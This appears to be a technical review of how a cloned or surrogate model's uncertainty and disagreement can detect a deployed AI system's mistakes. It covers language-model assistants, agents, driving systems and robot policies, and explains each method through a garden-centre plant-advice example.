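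The choice of score mattered more than cloning. On TruthfulQA, an uncloned model with the evidential score beat a clone with ordinary entropy for every original model. The garden centre's alarm uses entropy, so it might gain more from switching to the evidential score than from training on the log. This may not hold for other questions, because entropy did better than the evidential score for Qwen3 on BioASQ and TriviaQA.

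Larger clones were not consistently better. With Llama 2 70B as the original, clones with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters reached AUROCs of 0.777, 0.802 and 0.780. The researchers suggest that the smallest lacked capacity and that the largest was overconfident, as bigger models tend to be. Without cloning, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.780, the same as the 8-billion-parameter clone. These differences come from one original and one dataset and are too small to establish an ideal size, but they suggest that choosing a suitable small model can matter as much as cloning it.

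These results may be inflated because half of the cloning prompts came from TruthfulQA, the dataset used for the test, so the clone was trained on similar questions. Some questions may also have been in both sets. If 50 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions were cloning prompts, at least 33 of those must also have been among the 800 test questions. This overlap can't account for much, because 33 questions are only 4% of the test, and the clone was trained on the original's answers to them but not on whether those answers were right. Training on similar questions is also realistic, because a garden centre's log consists of the questions it wants to monitor. But the results don't show how well a clone would do on a subject missing from its log.

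The grading is a bigger concern. For TruthfulQA, the researchers counted an answer as correct if BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity between texts, rated it close enough to a reference answer. A true answer in unusual wording can fail that test, and unusual wording also makes a small model uncertain. The surrogate could therefore appear to detect mistakes when it was only detecting odd phrasing. For BioASQ and TriviaQA, a language model judged correctness, and the AUROCs were mostly lower. The grading might explain part of the gap between the two studies of GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, where one uncloned surrogate scored under 0.55 and the other 0.778. But the 2023 test also used multiple-choice questions and ignored GPT-4's answer, so the studies differ in several ways.

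Surrogates that weren't trained to imitate the target model have also worked on questions about images. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) used three open models, without any extra training, to help score GPT-4o's answers to 3,000 such questions. The choice of model family again made more difference than size. The AUROC was 0.89 with both versions of LLaVA, although one was nearly twice the size of the other, and 0.84 with a version of Llama 3.2.

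### Surprise and uncertainty

A second model can react to the original's answer in two ways. It can be uncertain about what should come next, or it can be surprised by what the original wrote. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured both, using pairs of open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their uncertainty score is the second model's average entropy over the words of the answer. Their surprise score is

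exp(−(1/T) Σ ln q(yₜ))

where T is the number of words or word parts in the answer and q(yₜ) is the probability the second model gave to each one. If the answer is the single word "daily" and the second model gave it 5%, the surprise is 20. If it gave "daily" 80%, the surprise is 1.25.

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, surprise had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the original's own entropy. The following pairs show how the two scores can differ.

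| Original | Second model | Test | Original's entropy | Second model's entropy | Second model's surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Qwen 7B | MMLU | 0.503 | 0.697 | 0.896 |
| Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 7B | MMLU | 0.588 | 0.583 | 0.841 |
| Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 0.859 | 0.922 | 0.825 |
| Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B | TriviaQA | 0.859 | 0.875 | 0.772 |

On MMLU, OLMo's own entropy was no better than chance at identifying its mistakes, but Qwen's surprise at OLMo's answers identified them well. On TriviaQA, by contrast, Qwen's entropy did better than its surprise. In the last pair of models, the original model's surprise at its own answer scored 0.885, higher than both of Qwen's scores. A second model is therefore not always worth adding when the original model's probabilities are available.

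The AUROC of surprise as a predictor of errors on MMLU had almost no relationship with the gap in accuracy between the two models (a correlation of 0.11). Gorbett and Jana conclude that differences between the models matter more there than whether the second model is better. A stronger second model did help on TriviaQA, though.

A clone copies many of the original's mistakes, so we expect cloning to weaken the surprise score even where it improves an entropy alarm. Gorbett and Jana used only uncloned models, so they did not test this.

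### Confidently wrong answers

Surprise is most valuable when the original is consistently wrong, as the assistant is about orchids, because repeated sampling then produces matching answers and suggests high confidence. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, address this by comparing the original's answers with those of other models. They measure the similarity of two answers on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, and define three quantities:

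- AU = 1 − the average similarity among the original's own answers
- TU = 1 − the average similarity between the original's answers and the other models' answers
- EU = TU − AU

The assistant gives identical answers about orchids, so AU is 0. If rival assistants mostly say "weekly" and the assistant's answers have an average similarity of 0.4 to theirs, TU and EU are both 0.6, which makes the mistake detectable.

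The researchers tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. To make the comparison fair, each method used ten answers, either ten from the original model or two from each of the five models. Among the 5% of answers where the original model was most consistent, which is where sampling alone fails, EU was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Across all tasks and models, the AUROC was 0.75 for TU and 0.71 for AU. The largest gain was on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The average AUROC there rose from 0.58 to 0.73.

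Sampling more answers from the original model did not close the gap. On TriviaQA, 20 answers from Mistral gave an AUROC of 0.76, while one answer from each of five models gave 0.87. The benefit extended to commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The AUROC there rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to chance.

Disagreement helped much less on TruthfulQA, where its average AUROC was 0.56, compared with 0.53 for sampling. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of acceptable answers, which makes models disagree even when they are right. Disagreement worked best on questions with one correct answer that models would phrase similarly. The watering advice in the garden centre example meets that condition, but advice on designing a flower bed would not.

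The experiment closest to cloning replaced the other models with altered copies of the original. The researchers added random noise to the less important parts of its weights and compared the copies' answers with the original's. This sometimes worked better than sampling, but the overall improvement was smaller than with models from other companies. A clone learns from the original's answers and doesn't inherit its weights, so it may resemble the original less than these copies do. Still, the result suggests that a method that looks for disagreement works less well when the second model closely resembles the original.

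Even models from different companies can share confident mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. The difference was statistically significant for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not for the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, which shared only 12 failures with GPT-4.1. The models consistently repeated these wrong answers when asked again, so neither sampling one model repeatedly nor comparing models from the two companies would have flagged them. The sample is small, and the answer key may be wrong on at least one question, where every model chose the same alternative to the listed answer.

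### Stated confidence and graded answers

A model's stated confidence can predict its errors better now than it did in 2023. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) measured how well GPT-4.1 could assess its own answers, though it did not test surrogates. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, GPT-4.1's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.55 for GPT-4 in the 2023 study. On school science questions it reached 0.90, higher than any of the clones' results above. On SimpleQA it was only 0.63, while the variation among 21 sampled answers gave 0.77. The two studies used different prompts and samples, but the improvement on CommonsenseQA is large enough that a surrogate's earlier advantage over stated confidence can't be assumed to hold.

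The paper's own method finds the 20 already graded questions most similar to each new question and records how many of them the original model got right. A simple classifier combines this count with stated confidence and the sampling scores to predict whether the new answer is correct. For GPT-4.1, the AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.91 on four datasets. Most of that performance came from stated confidence and the sampling scores. Without the sampled answers, the classifier's AUROC was at most about 0.03 higher than that of stated confidence alone, and on science questions it was no higher.

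Such a classifier may also work for models other than the one it was built for. In an earlier study, *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (2024), Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues trained classifiers on how much a model's answers changed when they reworded or rearranged the prompt. A classifier trained on one model's graded answers also worked for other models on the same dataset. It still needed the new model's responses to altered prompts, so the result shows that unstable answers are a similar warning sign across models, not that the models fail on the same questions.

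The garden centre could train such a classifier on some of the answers it grades when testing its alarm, perhaps with the clone's entropy as one of the inputs. The clone would then be worth keeping only if its entropy made the classifier more accurate than it would be with only the inputs that are easier to obtain.

### Reasoning models and agents

Models that reason at length before answering are a problem for any method based on word probabilities. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and found that reasoning tended to make the probability of the final answer a worse guide to whether it was right. The reasoning has already reached a conclusion by the time the model writes its answer, so the answer is easy to predict even when the conclusion is wrong. A surrogate that reads the original's reasoning might assign high probability to wrong answers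 for the same reason. One that reads only the question and the answer would avoid this but have less information about where the reasoning went wrong.

Agents raise the stakes, because a wrong answer may be an order or a refund that has already gone through. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, used uncloned open models to score the individual actions of five agents, such as database queries and pieces of code. The surrogate sees the same context as the agent and the action it proposes. One of their scores asks the surrogate whether the action is correct and compares the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". Another looks at the details of the action:

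log P(detail | context and request) − log P(detail | context alone)

Suppose the garden centre has an agent that places orders. A customer asks for two lavender plants and the agent orders one. Most customers want one of each item, so the surrogate might give "one" a probability of 60% without seeing the request. After seeing it, the surrogate might give "one" only 5%. The score is log₂(0.05/0.60), or −3.6 bits, which marks the quantity as doubtful. The probability alone would be less informative, because a common quantity can look plausible whatever the customer asked for.

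The most striking result came from 139 hard programming problems, where the surrogate's yes-or-no probability predicted whether the agent's code was correct with an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. The surrogate in this test was a large open model, so the result doesn't show what a small one could do. With smaller surrogates, the advantage over stated confidence averaged only 0.022 across five other datasets.

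Zhao and colleagues also compared two confidence measures from the same surrogate. On five of six datasets, its yes-or-no probability had an AUROC 0.09 to 0.18 higher than the confidence it stated as a number from 0 to 100. This helps explain how a smaller model can give better confidence estimates than a commercial agent, which provides only a stated number.

Whether a surrogate beats repeated sampling depends on the agent. Two agents from a widely used commercial family produced the same action in 94% to 96% of repeated attempts. For them, agreement among five attempts had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62, while the surrogate's score for the details reached 0.72 to 0.77. Two other agents varied more, and for them agreement reached 0.76 to 0.81, which the surrogate did not clearly beat. The surrogate method failed on a customer-service benchmark where agents mostly went wrong by leaving out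 a necessary action, because the surrogate scores only the actions an agent proposes.

The researchers also gave the agent the surrogate's score along with the result of each action. This raised the share of completed tasks by 12 and 14 percentage points on two benchmarks. In a setting where errors gave no other sign, the agent did 8 points better with the real scores than with random scores used as a control. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from prompting the agent to look again, whatever the score was.

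Results for whole tasks are worse. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) scored agents' actions with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not been trained to imitate them, and used the scores to predict whether the whole task would succeed. Every version of the method separated successes from failures poorly. One reason is that multiplying the probabilities of all the words in an action gives longer actions lower scores. If the model gives each word a probability of 97%, an action of 20 words gets 54%, while one of 200 words gets 0.2%. Harder tasks had longer actions, so almost all the scores were near zero. Averaging over the words removes that problem, but the averaged scores were still poor predictors. An agent can also fail when each step is plausible on its own, for example by correctly ordering a plant that the customer has already cancelled.

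Neither study trained its surrogate on the agent's own actions, so neither shows whether a clone would do better. A clone trained on those actions would at least learn how the agent formats its queries and which tools it prefers, which would remove some uncertainty unrelated to mistakes.

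## Evidence from driving systems and robots

A driving system's outputs affect its later inputs, because how it steers now determines what its camera shows a second later. Likewise, the water the garden centre's irrigation controller pours today changes how dry the soil is tomorrow. The plant assistant is different, because its answer to one customer doesn't affect what the next customer asks. A small mistake can lead a driving system or irrigation controller into situations it rarely meets, where further mistakes are more likely. If the clone also has few records of those situations, its uncertainty should rise just as the original becomes more likely to fail.

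### How errors compound

Behaviour cloning means training a policy on another policy's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the mistakes of a policy trained this way can compound once it takes control. Suppose that while the original is in control, the clone would act differently on an average share e of the steps. If the clone then takes over for T steps, the bound on its mistakes is

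expected mistakes ≤ e × T²

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, so the clone may go wrong on every step. This can happen if its mismatches all fall at the start. A clone of a driving system might always turn the wrong way out of a car park, and so never reach the other 99 steps, where it would have matched the original. If the clone instead has a 1% chance of a mismatch at each step and can't undo any of them, it has a 63% chance of making at least one and spends an average of 37 steps off course. Real systems usually do better because they recover from many mistakes.

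When a clone only monitors, the original policy keeps control, so a wrong prediction at one step doesn't change the next input. With an error rate of e per step, the expected number of mismatches over T steps is therefore e × T, which is 1 here. A clone can be accurate enough to monitor a driving system even if it would crash when driving.

That calculation assumes that the original keeps visiting states like those in the log, but the original can drift too. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) explain drift in terms of the states that a policy can reach through its own actions. A good driver reaches only a small set of states because it avoids those that tend to end in a crash, so records of good driving contain little about how to recover from them.

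Suppose the irrigation controller gives slightly too little water in hot weather. The soil dries out more each day, and after two weeks of heat it is drier than in any record. The clone's mismatch rate may now be far above 1%. However, several clones trained on different parts of the log would probably disagree, which would set off the alarm while the plants can still be saved. If the same drift happens every summer, the log will contain plenty of very dry soil, and the clones will copy the controller's inadequate response without raising an alarm.

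### Handing control back to an expert

DAgger (dataset aggregation) reduces compounding errors by letting the learner take control during training. An expert records what it would have done in each state the learner reaches, and the learner retrains on all the records so far. The expert corresponds to the original, and the learner to the clone. But letting a half-trained learner drive is risky, and labeling every step is a lot of work for the expert.

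Zhang and Cho addressed both problems with SafeDAgger, which adds a small network that uses the learner's internal features to predict whether the learner's steering angle will differ from the expert's by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. They tested the method in a racing simulator. The expert was a rule-based program that was given the exact positions of other cars, while the learner received only a camera image.

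A learner trained only on the expert's driving could not drive well by itself. When the safety network could hand control to the expert, the same learner drove perfectly on three unfamiliar tracks. The expert was in control 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. In a sample of camera frames, the network seemed to mainly flag those showing other cars or sharp bends.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, measured the learner's doubt by training several copies of it. Under their rule, the learner may act only if

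‖ā − a\*‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ

where ā is the average of the copies' actions, a\* is the expert's action, σ² is the variance among the copies, and τ and χ are thresholds. They call the first condition the discrepancy rule and the second the doubt rule. *CubeDAgger* (2025), a more recent method, takes the same pair of conditions as its starting point.

To compare the two rules, the researchers trained ten networks to balance a pendulum, a task simple enough that they could map the states in which each rule let the learner act. They set the thresholds so that both rules allowed the same number of states. The doubt rule mostly allowed states close to recorded ones. The discrepancy rule also allowed scattered and often dangerous states in which the learner matched the expert by chance. A disagreement check has the same weakness, as in the pitcher plant example.

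Both methods give control to the expert when the learner is uncertain. A monitor would instead treat the clone's uncertainty as a reason to stop trusting the original policy. The DAgger experiments show that a learner's uncertainty helps predict its own failures, but they assume the expert is sound, so they provide no direct evidence about when an expert fails.

One assumption behind EnsembleDAgger would support monitoring, however. Menda and colleagues assume that an expert keeps away from danger, so states unlike those in its records are probably closer to failure. If that is true of the original policy, the states where the clone is uncertain are dangerous for the original too. But they acknowledge that this conflates safety with familiarity, and that some tasks force an expert to pass close to danger often. Suppose a self-driving van drives through a narrow gate every morning. The log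 has hundreds of records of the gate, so a clone is confident there, even though a small steering error would damage the van.

### A clone beside Tesla Autopilot

In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network, ran it alongside the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, and used disagreement between the two to predict when Autopilot would stop steering.

The researchers describe the network as independently trained to perform the same task as Autopilot, but its training data came from 420 hours of driving by 16 Teslas with Autopilot in control. The network learned to predict the steering angles recorded in those hours, which makes it a clone of Autopilot. Because most driving is straight ahead, the researchers selected about 100,000 training frames that covered steering angles up to 10 degrees in either direction more evenly. The network predicted steering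 best when its input was the change in the image over the previous second rather than a single frame.

This clone returns one steering angle and no measure of its own uncertainty, so the alarm relies on how much the two systems' angles differ. The researchers divide each angle by 10 degrees and add up the differences over one second, or 30 video frames. The best threshold was a total of 10, or an average difference of about 3.3 degrees per frame.

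They tested the alarm on 6,500 disengagements, which are occasions when the driver took over or Autopilot handed back control. They used disagreement to classify windows of driving, half from the seconds around disengagements and half from the rest of the driving, and 90.4% were classified correctly. The abstract describes this figure as the share of disengagements labelled as challenging that the method predicted, but the experiment included all disengagements and measured accuracy.

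That is impressive for such a simple signal, but the alarm would look less accurate in ordinary driving, where disengagements are rare. The researchers count the time from five seconds before each disengagement to one second after it, about 11 hours in total, or 2.6% of the 420 hours. If the alarm is wrong for 9.6% of the windows near a disengagement and 9.6% of the rest, only about one alarm in five would come near a disengagement. One of the six seconds falls after the takeover, when any disagreement may be between the clone and the driver rather than between the clone and Autopilot.

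A disengagement isn't necessarily a failure either. Fridman and colleagues treat every one as a situation that a person handled better, but a driver may also take over to leave the motorway. They did not compare disagreement with simpler warning signs, such as a sharp bend ahead. The result is therefore good evidence that a clone's disagreement can predict takeovers, but weaker evidence that it can predict failures. It also doesn't show whether disagreement can predict errors that the clone has copied, such as a habit of following old lane markings through roadworks.

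The same study tested disagreement between two image classifiers, neither of them a clone, that were trained on the same labelled photographs. The first was wrong on 25.2% of test images, and the two disagreed on 23.3%. If a person corrected every disagreement, the error rate would fall to 10.7%, compared with 19.3% if the person checked the same number of images at random. Both classifiers gave the same wrong answer on the remaining 10.7%, so even without cloning, disagreement failed to flag more than two fifths of the first classifier's mistakes.

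### Monitors that learn from successful runs

Many robot arms learn their tasks from human demonstrations. Collecting examples of failure can be slow or dangerous, so several recent monitors learn only from successful runs and raise an alarm when a new run looks different. None of these monitors uses a clone, but evaluating them tests whether unfamiliar inputs or uncertain actions accompany failure, which a clone's alarm also depends on.

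*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, which turns the robot's current observations, and sometimes its planned actions, into a single score and compares it with a threshold calculated from successful runs. Of the nine scores tested, the most consistent came from a network that learns to transform observations from successful demonstrations into random noise centred on zero. If a new observation ends up far from zero, it is unlike the successful ones. Random network distillation was the next best in simulation.

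The tests covered four simulated tasks and two on a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. In some runs the researchers changed the conditions, for example by moving a camera partway through. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures the monitor flags and the share of successes it lets pass. Random guessing would get 50%. Using whichever score worked best in each setting, the monitor averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. An operator wouldn't know in advance which score would work best, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

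False alarms were the main problem. When Xu and colleagues changed the conditions on the real robot but kept the threshold from ordinary runs, most scores flagged too many successful runs, and some flagged nearly all of them. The researchers point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so some alarms may have been reasonable. The learned scores also sometimes relied on simple facts about the robot, such as whether its gripper was open, rather than on the camera images.

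FIPER, which Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, reduces false alarms by requiring two warning signs at once. The first is an unfamiliar observation, which FIPER detects by applying random network distillation to the policy's internal representation of the scene. The second is uncertainty about what to do next, which FIPER measures by having the policy generate a batch of possible movement sequences and calculating how scattered they are. It uses entropy rather than variance because a robot often has several good ways to act. FIPER sums both scores over a short period, so a single odd frame doesn't set off the alarm.

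Across three simulated and two real tasks, the balanced accuracies were as follows.

| Alarm condition | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar observations only | 67% |
| Scattered actions only | 74% |
| Both | 78% |

When the monitor needed both unfamiliarity and uncertain actions to raise an alarm, it caught 91% of failures and let 65% of successes pass. When either sign was enough, it caught every failure but let only 5% of successes pass. Unfamiliarity was thus a much better sign of failure when the policy's actions were also uncertain. Results ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing a chair.

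The equivalent for a clone would be to require both disagreement among several clones and high output entropy. The entropy would depend on how well the clone had learned the variation in the original policy's actions, whereas FIPER samples actions from the original directly.

### Comparing copies of the policy

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, compared a policy with a second copy of it. They studied large policies that take camera images and a written instruction. These policies generate an action by starting from random numbers and moving them, step by step, towards a finished movement. At each step, the network gives a velocity, which is the direction and speed of the next change. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the KL divergence between two such policies is

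KL(p₁‖p₂) = ∫₀¹ [s/(1 − s)] E‖u₁ − u₂‖² ds

where s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished action, u₁ and u₂ are the two velocities, and E is the average over actions in progress under the first policy. The weight s/(1 − s) is 0.11 at s = 0.1 and 9 at s = 0.9, so disagreement late in the process counts for far more. In practice, they add up the weighted differences at a small number of steps. The resulting score is called velocity-field disagreement.

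The second policy learns from the same human demonstrations as the original, not from the original's behavior, so it is not a clone. Both policies start from the same pretrained model, and the researchers shuffle the demonstrations differently for each. Their disagreement therefore reflects gaps in the original's training data. A clone's uncertainty would reveal those gaps only if the log used to train it had them too.

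Velocity disagreement averaged 72% balanced accuracy over two simulated benchmarks and a set of real tasks, 8 percentage points above the best alternative, the leading score from FAIL-Detect. Its advantage in avoiding false alarms was larger. It raised no alarm on 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for the FAIL-Detect score and 54% for random network distillation. The real tests included unfamiliar objects in the background, such as fruit or a pan. An unfamiliar pan raises a score that measures only novelty, but it doesn't make two policies disagree if both ignore it. Disagreement among clones also concerns actions, so it might share this advantage.

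The entropy score from FIPER averaged 61% in these tests, against 74% in the earlier study. The tasks and policies were different, and the later study tested FIPER's two scores separately rather than together. Even so, the gap is a reason not to assume that a monitor's accuracy on one robot will carry over to another.

A second policy also slows the robot down. On the real tasks, it added 89 milliseconds to each decision and reached a balanced accuracy of 73%. Using four policies raised accuracy to 78% but increased the delay to 251 milliseconds. Replacing the second policy with a copy of the first with random changes to its weights lowered accuracy to 68% but cut the delay to 29 milliseconds.

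Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared a policy's actions with those of four copies whose weights had been disturbed. When they moved objects to new positions, this comparison predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.96 on tasks about spatial relationships but only 0.64 on tasks about handling different objects. Sampling the undisturbed policy several times gave 0.94 and 0.48. Disturbing the weights therefore added little on the spatial tasks, where the policy's own variability already predicted failure well.

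### Recognising tasks or predicting failures

In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) estimated uncertainty without a second policy. Their kernel-variance heads apply the Gaussian-process variance described earlier to the policy's internal representations, with the training demonstrations as the records. One head uses the policy's representation of the images and instruction, and the other uses a representation from a later stage, close to the action. Neither requires training the policy further. The first head scored 500 starting situations in 0.8 minutes, compared with 38.8 minutes for velocity disagreement.

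The researchers evaluated the heads on ten simulated household tasks, with a policy trained on demonstrations of only three. The policy succeeded in 70–88% of runs on those three and almost always failed on the other seven. They then gave it further demonstrations, chosen at random, and tested it again. The table below averages the two tests. The first measure is how well each score ranked the tasks by success rate. The second is the gain from handing the most uncertain situations to a stronger policy, on a scale where 0 is choosing situations at random and 1 is the best choice possible in hindsight.

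| Score | Rank correlation with task failure | Gain from handing over |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel variance, images and instruction | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Kernel variance, near the action | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Velocity disagreement | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | 0.82 | 0.52 |

The number of demonstrations for each task predicted failures at least as well as every uncertainty score. This number is the same for every run of a task, so it can't predict which runs of that task will fail. High results on this kind of test therefore mainly show that a score can distinguish well-covered tasks from poorly covered ones.

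Within a single task, the scores predicted failure only slightly better than chance. After the further training, the AUROC was 0.61 and 0.57 for the two heads and 0.55 for velocity disagreement. This is partly because about 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the same starting situation, which no score calculated before a run begins can predict. Only 20–25% came from consistent differences between starting situations of the same task.

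Keller and colleagues then varied the situations within each task more by changing the lighting, rewording instructions or covering a camera. This test used policies trained on demonstrations of all ten tasks. The AUROC within tasks rose to 0.79 and 0.76 for the heads and 0.75 for velocity disagreement. The scores can therefore identify likely failures within a task when something visible causes them, but the researchers chose these changes deliberately, and real failures may be less obvious.

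In the same experiment, unfamiliar inputs did not always make the robot fail. Mild noise in the images raised the score of a head that read only the wrist camera, but the robot succeeded as often as before. Among the changes that the head near the action detected almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others made the robot fail every time. Some rearrangements of the scene lowered the success rate by about 40 points, although this head detected them only moderately well. Overall, changes that were detected more strongly tended to lower the success rate more, with a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.79 depending on the score.

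An input can also be unfamiliar when each of its parts is familiar. The researchers gave the robot an instruction from another task, which named objects that weren't in the scene. Heads that read only the images or only the instruction did not detect the mismatch, but the heads that read the combined representation did, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 1.00. This is a reason to train a clone on whole inputs. Questions about watering a cactus and questions about ponds may both be common in the log even though questions about a cactus in a pond are not.

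The garden centre could run a simple check based on the demonstration count. It would count how often each plant appears in the log and see whether the rarest plants account for as many wrong answers as the plants on which the clone is most uncertain. If they do, it does not need to train a clone.

### What these results mean for a clone

The methods differ in what their second model or score learned from, and in what the researchers used it to predict.

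| Method | Learned from | Clone of the monitored system? | Used to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger, EnsembleDAgger | An expert's actions | No, the learner imitates the expert and is itself monitored | When the learner needs the expert |
| Arguing Machines | Autopilot's steering | Yes | Disengagements |
| FAIL-Detect | Successful demonstrations | No | Failed runs |
| FIPER | The policy's successful runs | No | Failed runs |
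| Velocity disagreement | The original's training demonstrations | No | Failed runs |
| Kernel variance | The original's training demonstrations | No | Failure rates of tasks and situations |

Only the Autopilot study trained a clone of the system it monitored, and it measured disagreement rather than uncertainty. The robot studies tested only whether unfamiliar inputs or uncertain actions predict failure, and most had access to information that an outside operator lacks, such as the policy's weights, internal representations or training demonstrations.

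The robot monitors had another advantage because their training data left out failures, which a clone's log normally includes. If a robot drops the same kind of cup every day, the dropped cup is still unusual for a monitor trained only on successes, but not for a clone trained on the full log. These monitors' accuracy may therefore overstate what an ordinary clone could achieve.

An operator could give a clone the same advantage by removing failed runs from the log before training. This requires labeling each run as a success or failure, which is easy for many robot tasks because a camera or a scale can check whether the block is in the box. The clone would then learn how the original acts in successful runs, and it would be more likely to be uncertain when a run starts to resemble a failure. Removing failures would take much more work for the plant assistant, because the head gardener would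 have to grade every answer in the log.

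## When the clone's uncertainty and the original's failures come apart

On any input, the clone is either certain or uncertain, and the original is either right or wrong. With the alarm threshold at 1.2 bits, the ten plants listed earlier cover all four combinations.

| | Original right | Original wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clone certain | Correct silence (tomato and five others) | Missed failure (orchid) |
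| Clone uncertain | False alarm (air plant) | Correct alarm (pitcher plant, Venus flytrap) |

A false alarm takes up a few minutes of the garden centre staff's time, while a customer loses a plant when a failure is missed. It is hard to reduce both kinds of error at once, because training the clone on a longer log makes it more certain of the answers the original gives consistently, whether they are right or wrong.

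### Inputs that the clone cannot see

False alarms can arise because the original has information that the log leaves out. Suppose the assistant can look up the weather where a customer lives. It tells customers in dry districts to water hydrangeas daily and customers in wet districts to water them weekly, and both answers are right. The log holds only questions and answers, so if half the customers live in each kind of district, the clone predicts an even split. If a is the answer, x the question and h the hidden input, the entropy of a perfectly trained clone is

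H(a | x) = H(a | x, h) + I(a; h | x)

The first term, the uncertainty left for someone who knows the hidden input, is zero here. The second term, the mutual information, is the number of bits the hidden input reveals about the answer, which is 1.

A longer log doesn't reduce the second term. Training several clones doesn't reveal the problem either, because they all predict the same even split. The log shows the same split for hydrangeas and begonias, but the original is undecided only about begonias. The garden centre could tell the two cases apart by asking the same question several times from one account, because the assistant's answer would vary for begonias but not for hydrangeas.

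*Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (2026) describes a robot trained to copy another controller, the teacher. It treats imitation as possible only if the teacher takes the same action in situations that the student cannot tell apart. The researchers fixed violations of this condition by changing the teacher. An operator who rents the original can't change it, and can only try to add the missing input to the log.

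Inputs hidden from a surrogate can also make it wrong, as well as uncertain. *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (2026) describes networks that stand in for slow simulations of fusion plasma. One of them failed on fusion machines outside its training data, and hidden inputs were a main reason.

### Causal confusion

Giving the clone more inputs can also make it perform worse. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings, one whose input includes both the road and the dashboard, while the other's input shows only the road. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes, so the first network learns to brake when the light is on. It matches the recordings well but drives badly, because the light stays off until the car is already braking.

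To test this, they added the previous action to the input in several simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, the network given the previous action predicted unseen recordings better but played worse. They also cite an earlier driving study that compared a network given the car's recent positions with one that wasn't. The network with the positions had lower prediction error (a perplexity of 0.834, against 0.989), but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

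These clones took control. When a clone only monitors, the original keeps driving, so the brake light still predicts braking and the clone seems to imitate the original very well. But suppose a pedestrian steps out and the original fails to brake. The light is off, so the clone confidently predicts no braking, and neither its entropy nor a disagreement check raises an alarm. If the original does brake, the clone is confidently wrong until the light comes on. This is an inference from how the shortcut works, since de Haan and colleagues did not test monitors.

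Similar shortcuts are common. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies clones that see recent observations and learn to repeat the previous action. Drivers mostly keep doing what they were just doing, so this prediction is nearly always right, but it is wrong when the action needs to change. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a clone that is given the car's speed and learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the paper's own case, copying an input reproduces the recorded output exactly, so more data can't remove the shortcut. The paper describes the problem as unsolved, because each instance has needed its own fix or expensive queries to the expert.

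De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that took far fewer such queries than DAgger. They train one network to predict the expert's action from many different subsets of the inputs, find the situations where these predictions disagree most, and ask the expert what it would do there. This method could suit a monitor, because the operator needs to know only what the original would do in those situations, not what the correct action is. The original must be available to answer, though, which is easier to arrange with a chatbot or a simulator than with a car on the road.

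### Missing records and small clones

The air plant is a simpler kind of false alarm, caused by a gap in the log that was not in the original's training data. The garden centre can fill this gap by asking the assistant a few dozen questions about air plants and adding the answers to the log, without grading them. But this would also stop the alarm if the answers were wrong.

A clone can also be too small to learn what the original does. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, trained small "student" networks to imitate larger "teacher" networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. Imitation clearly reduced the KL divergence between the student's and teacher's predictions for students with 16,000 parameters or more. A Transformer student with about 1,000 parameters ended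 up as far from its teacher as the same network trained without a teacher. Imitation still brought a student with a different architecture and about 2,000 parameters slightly closer to its teacher, so size is not the only limit.

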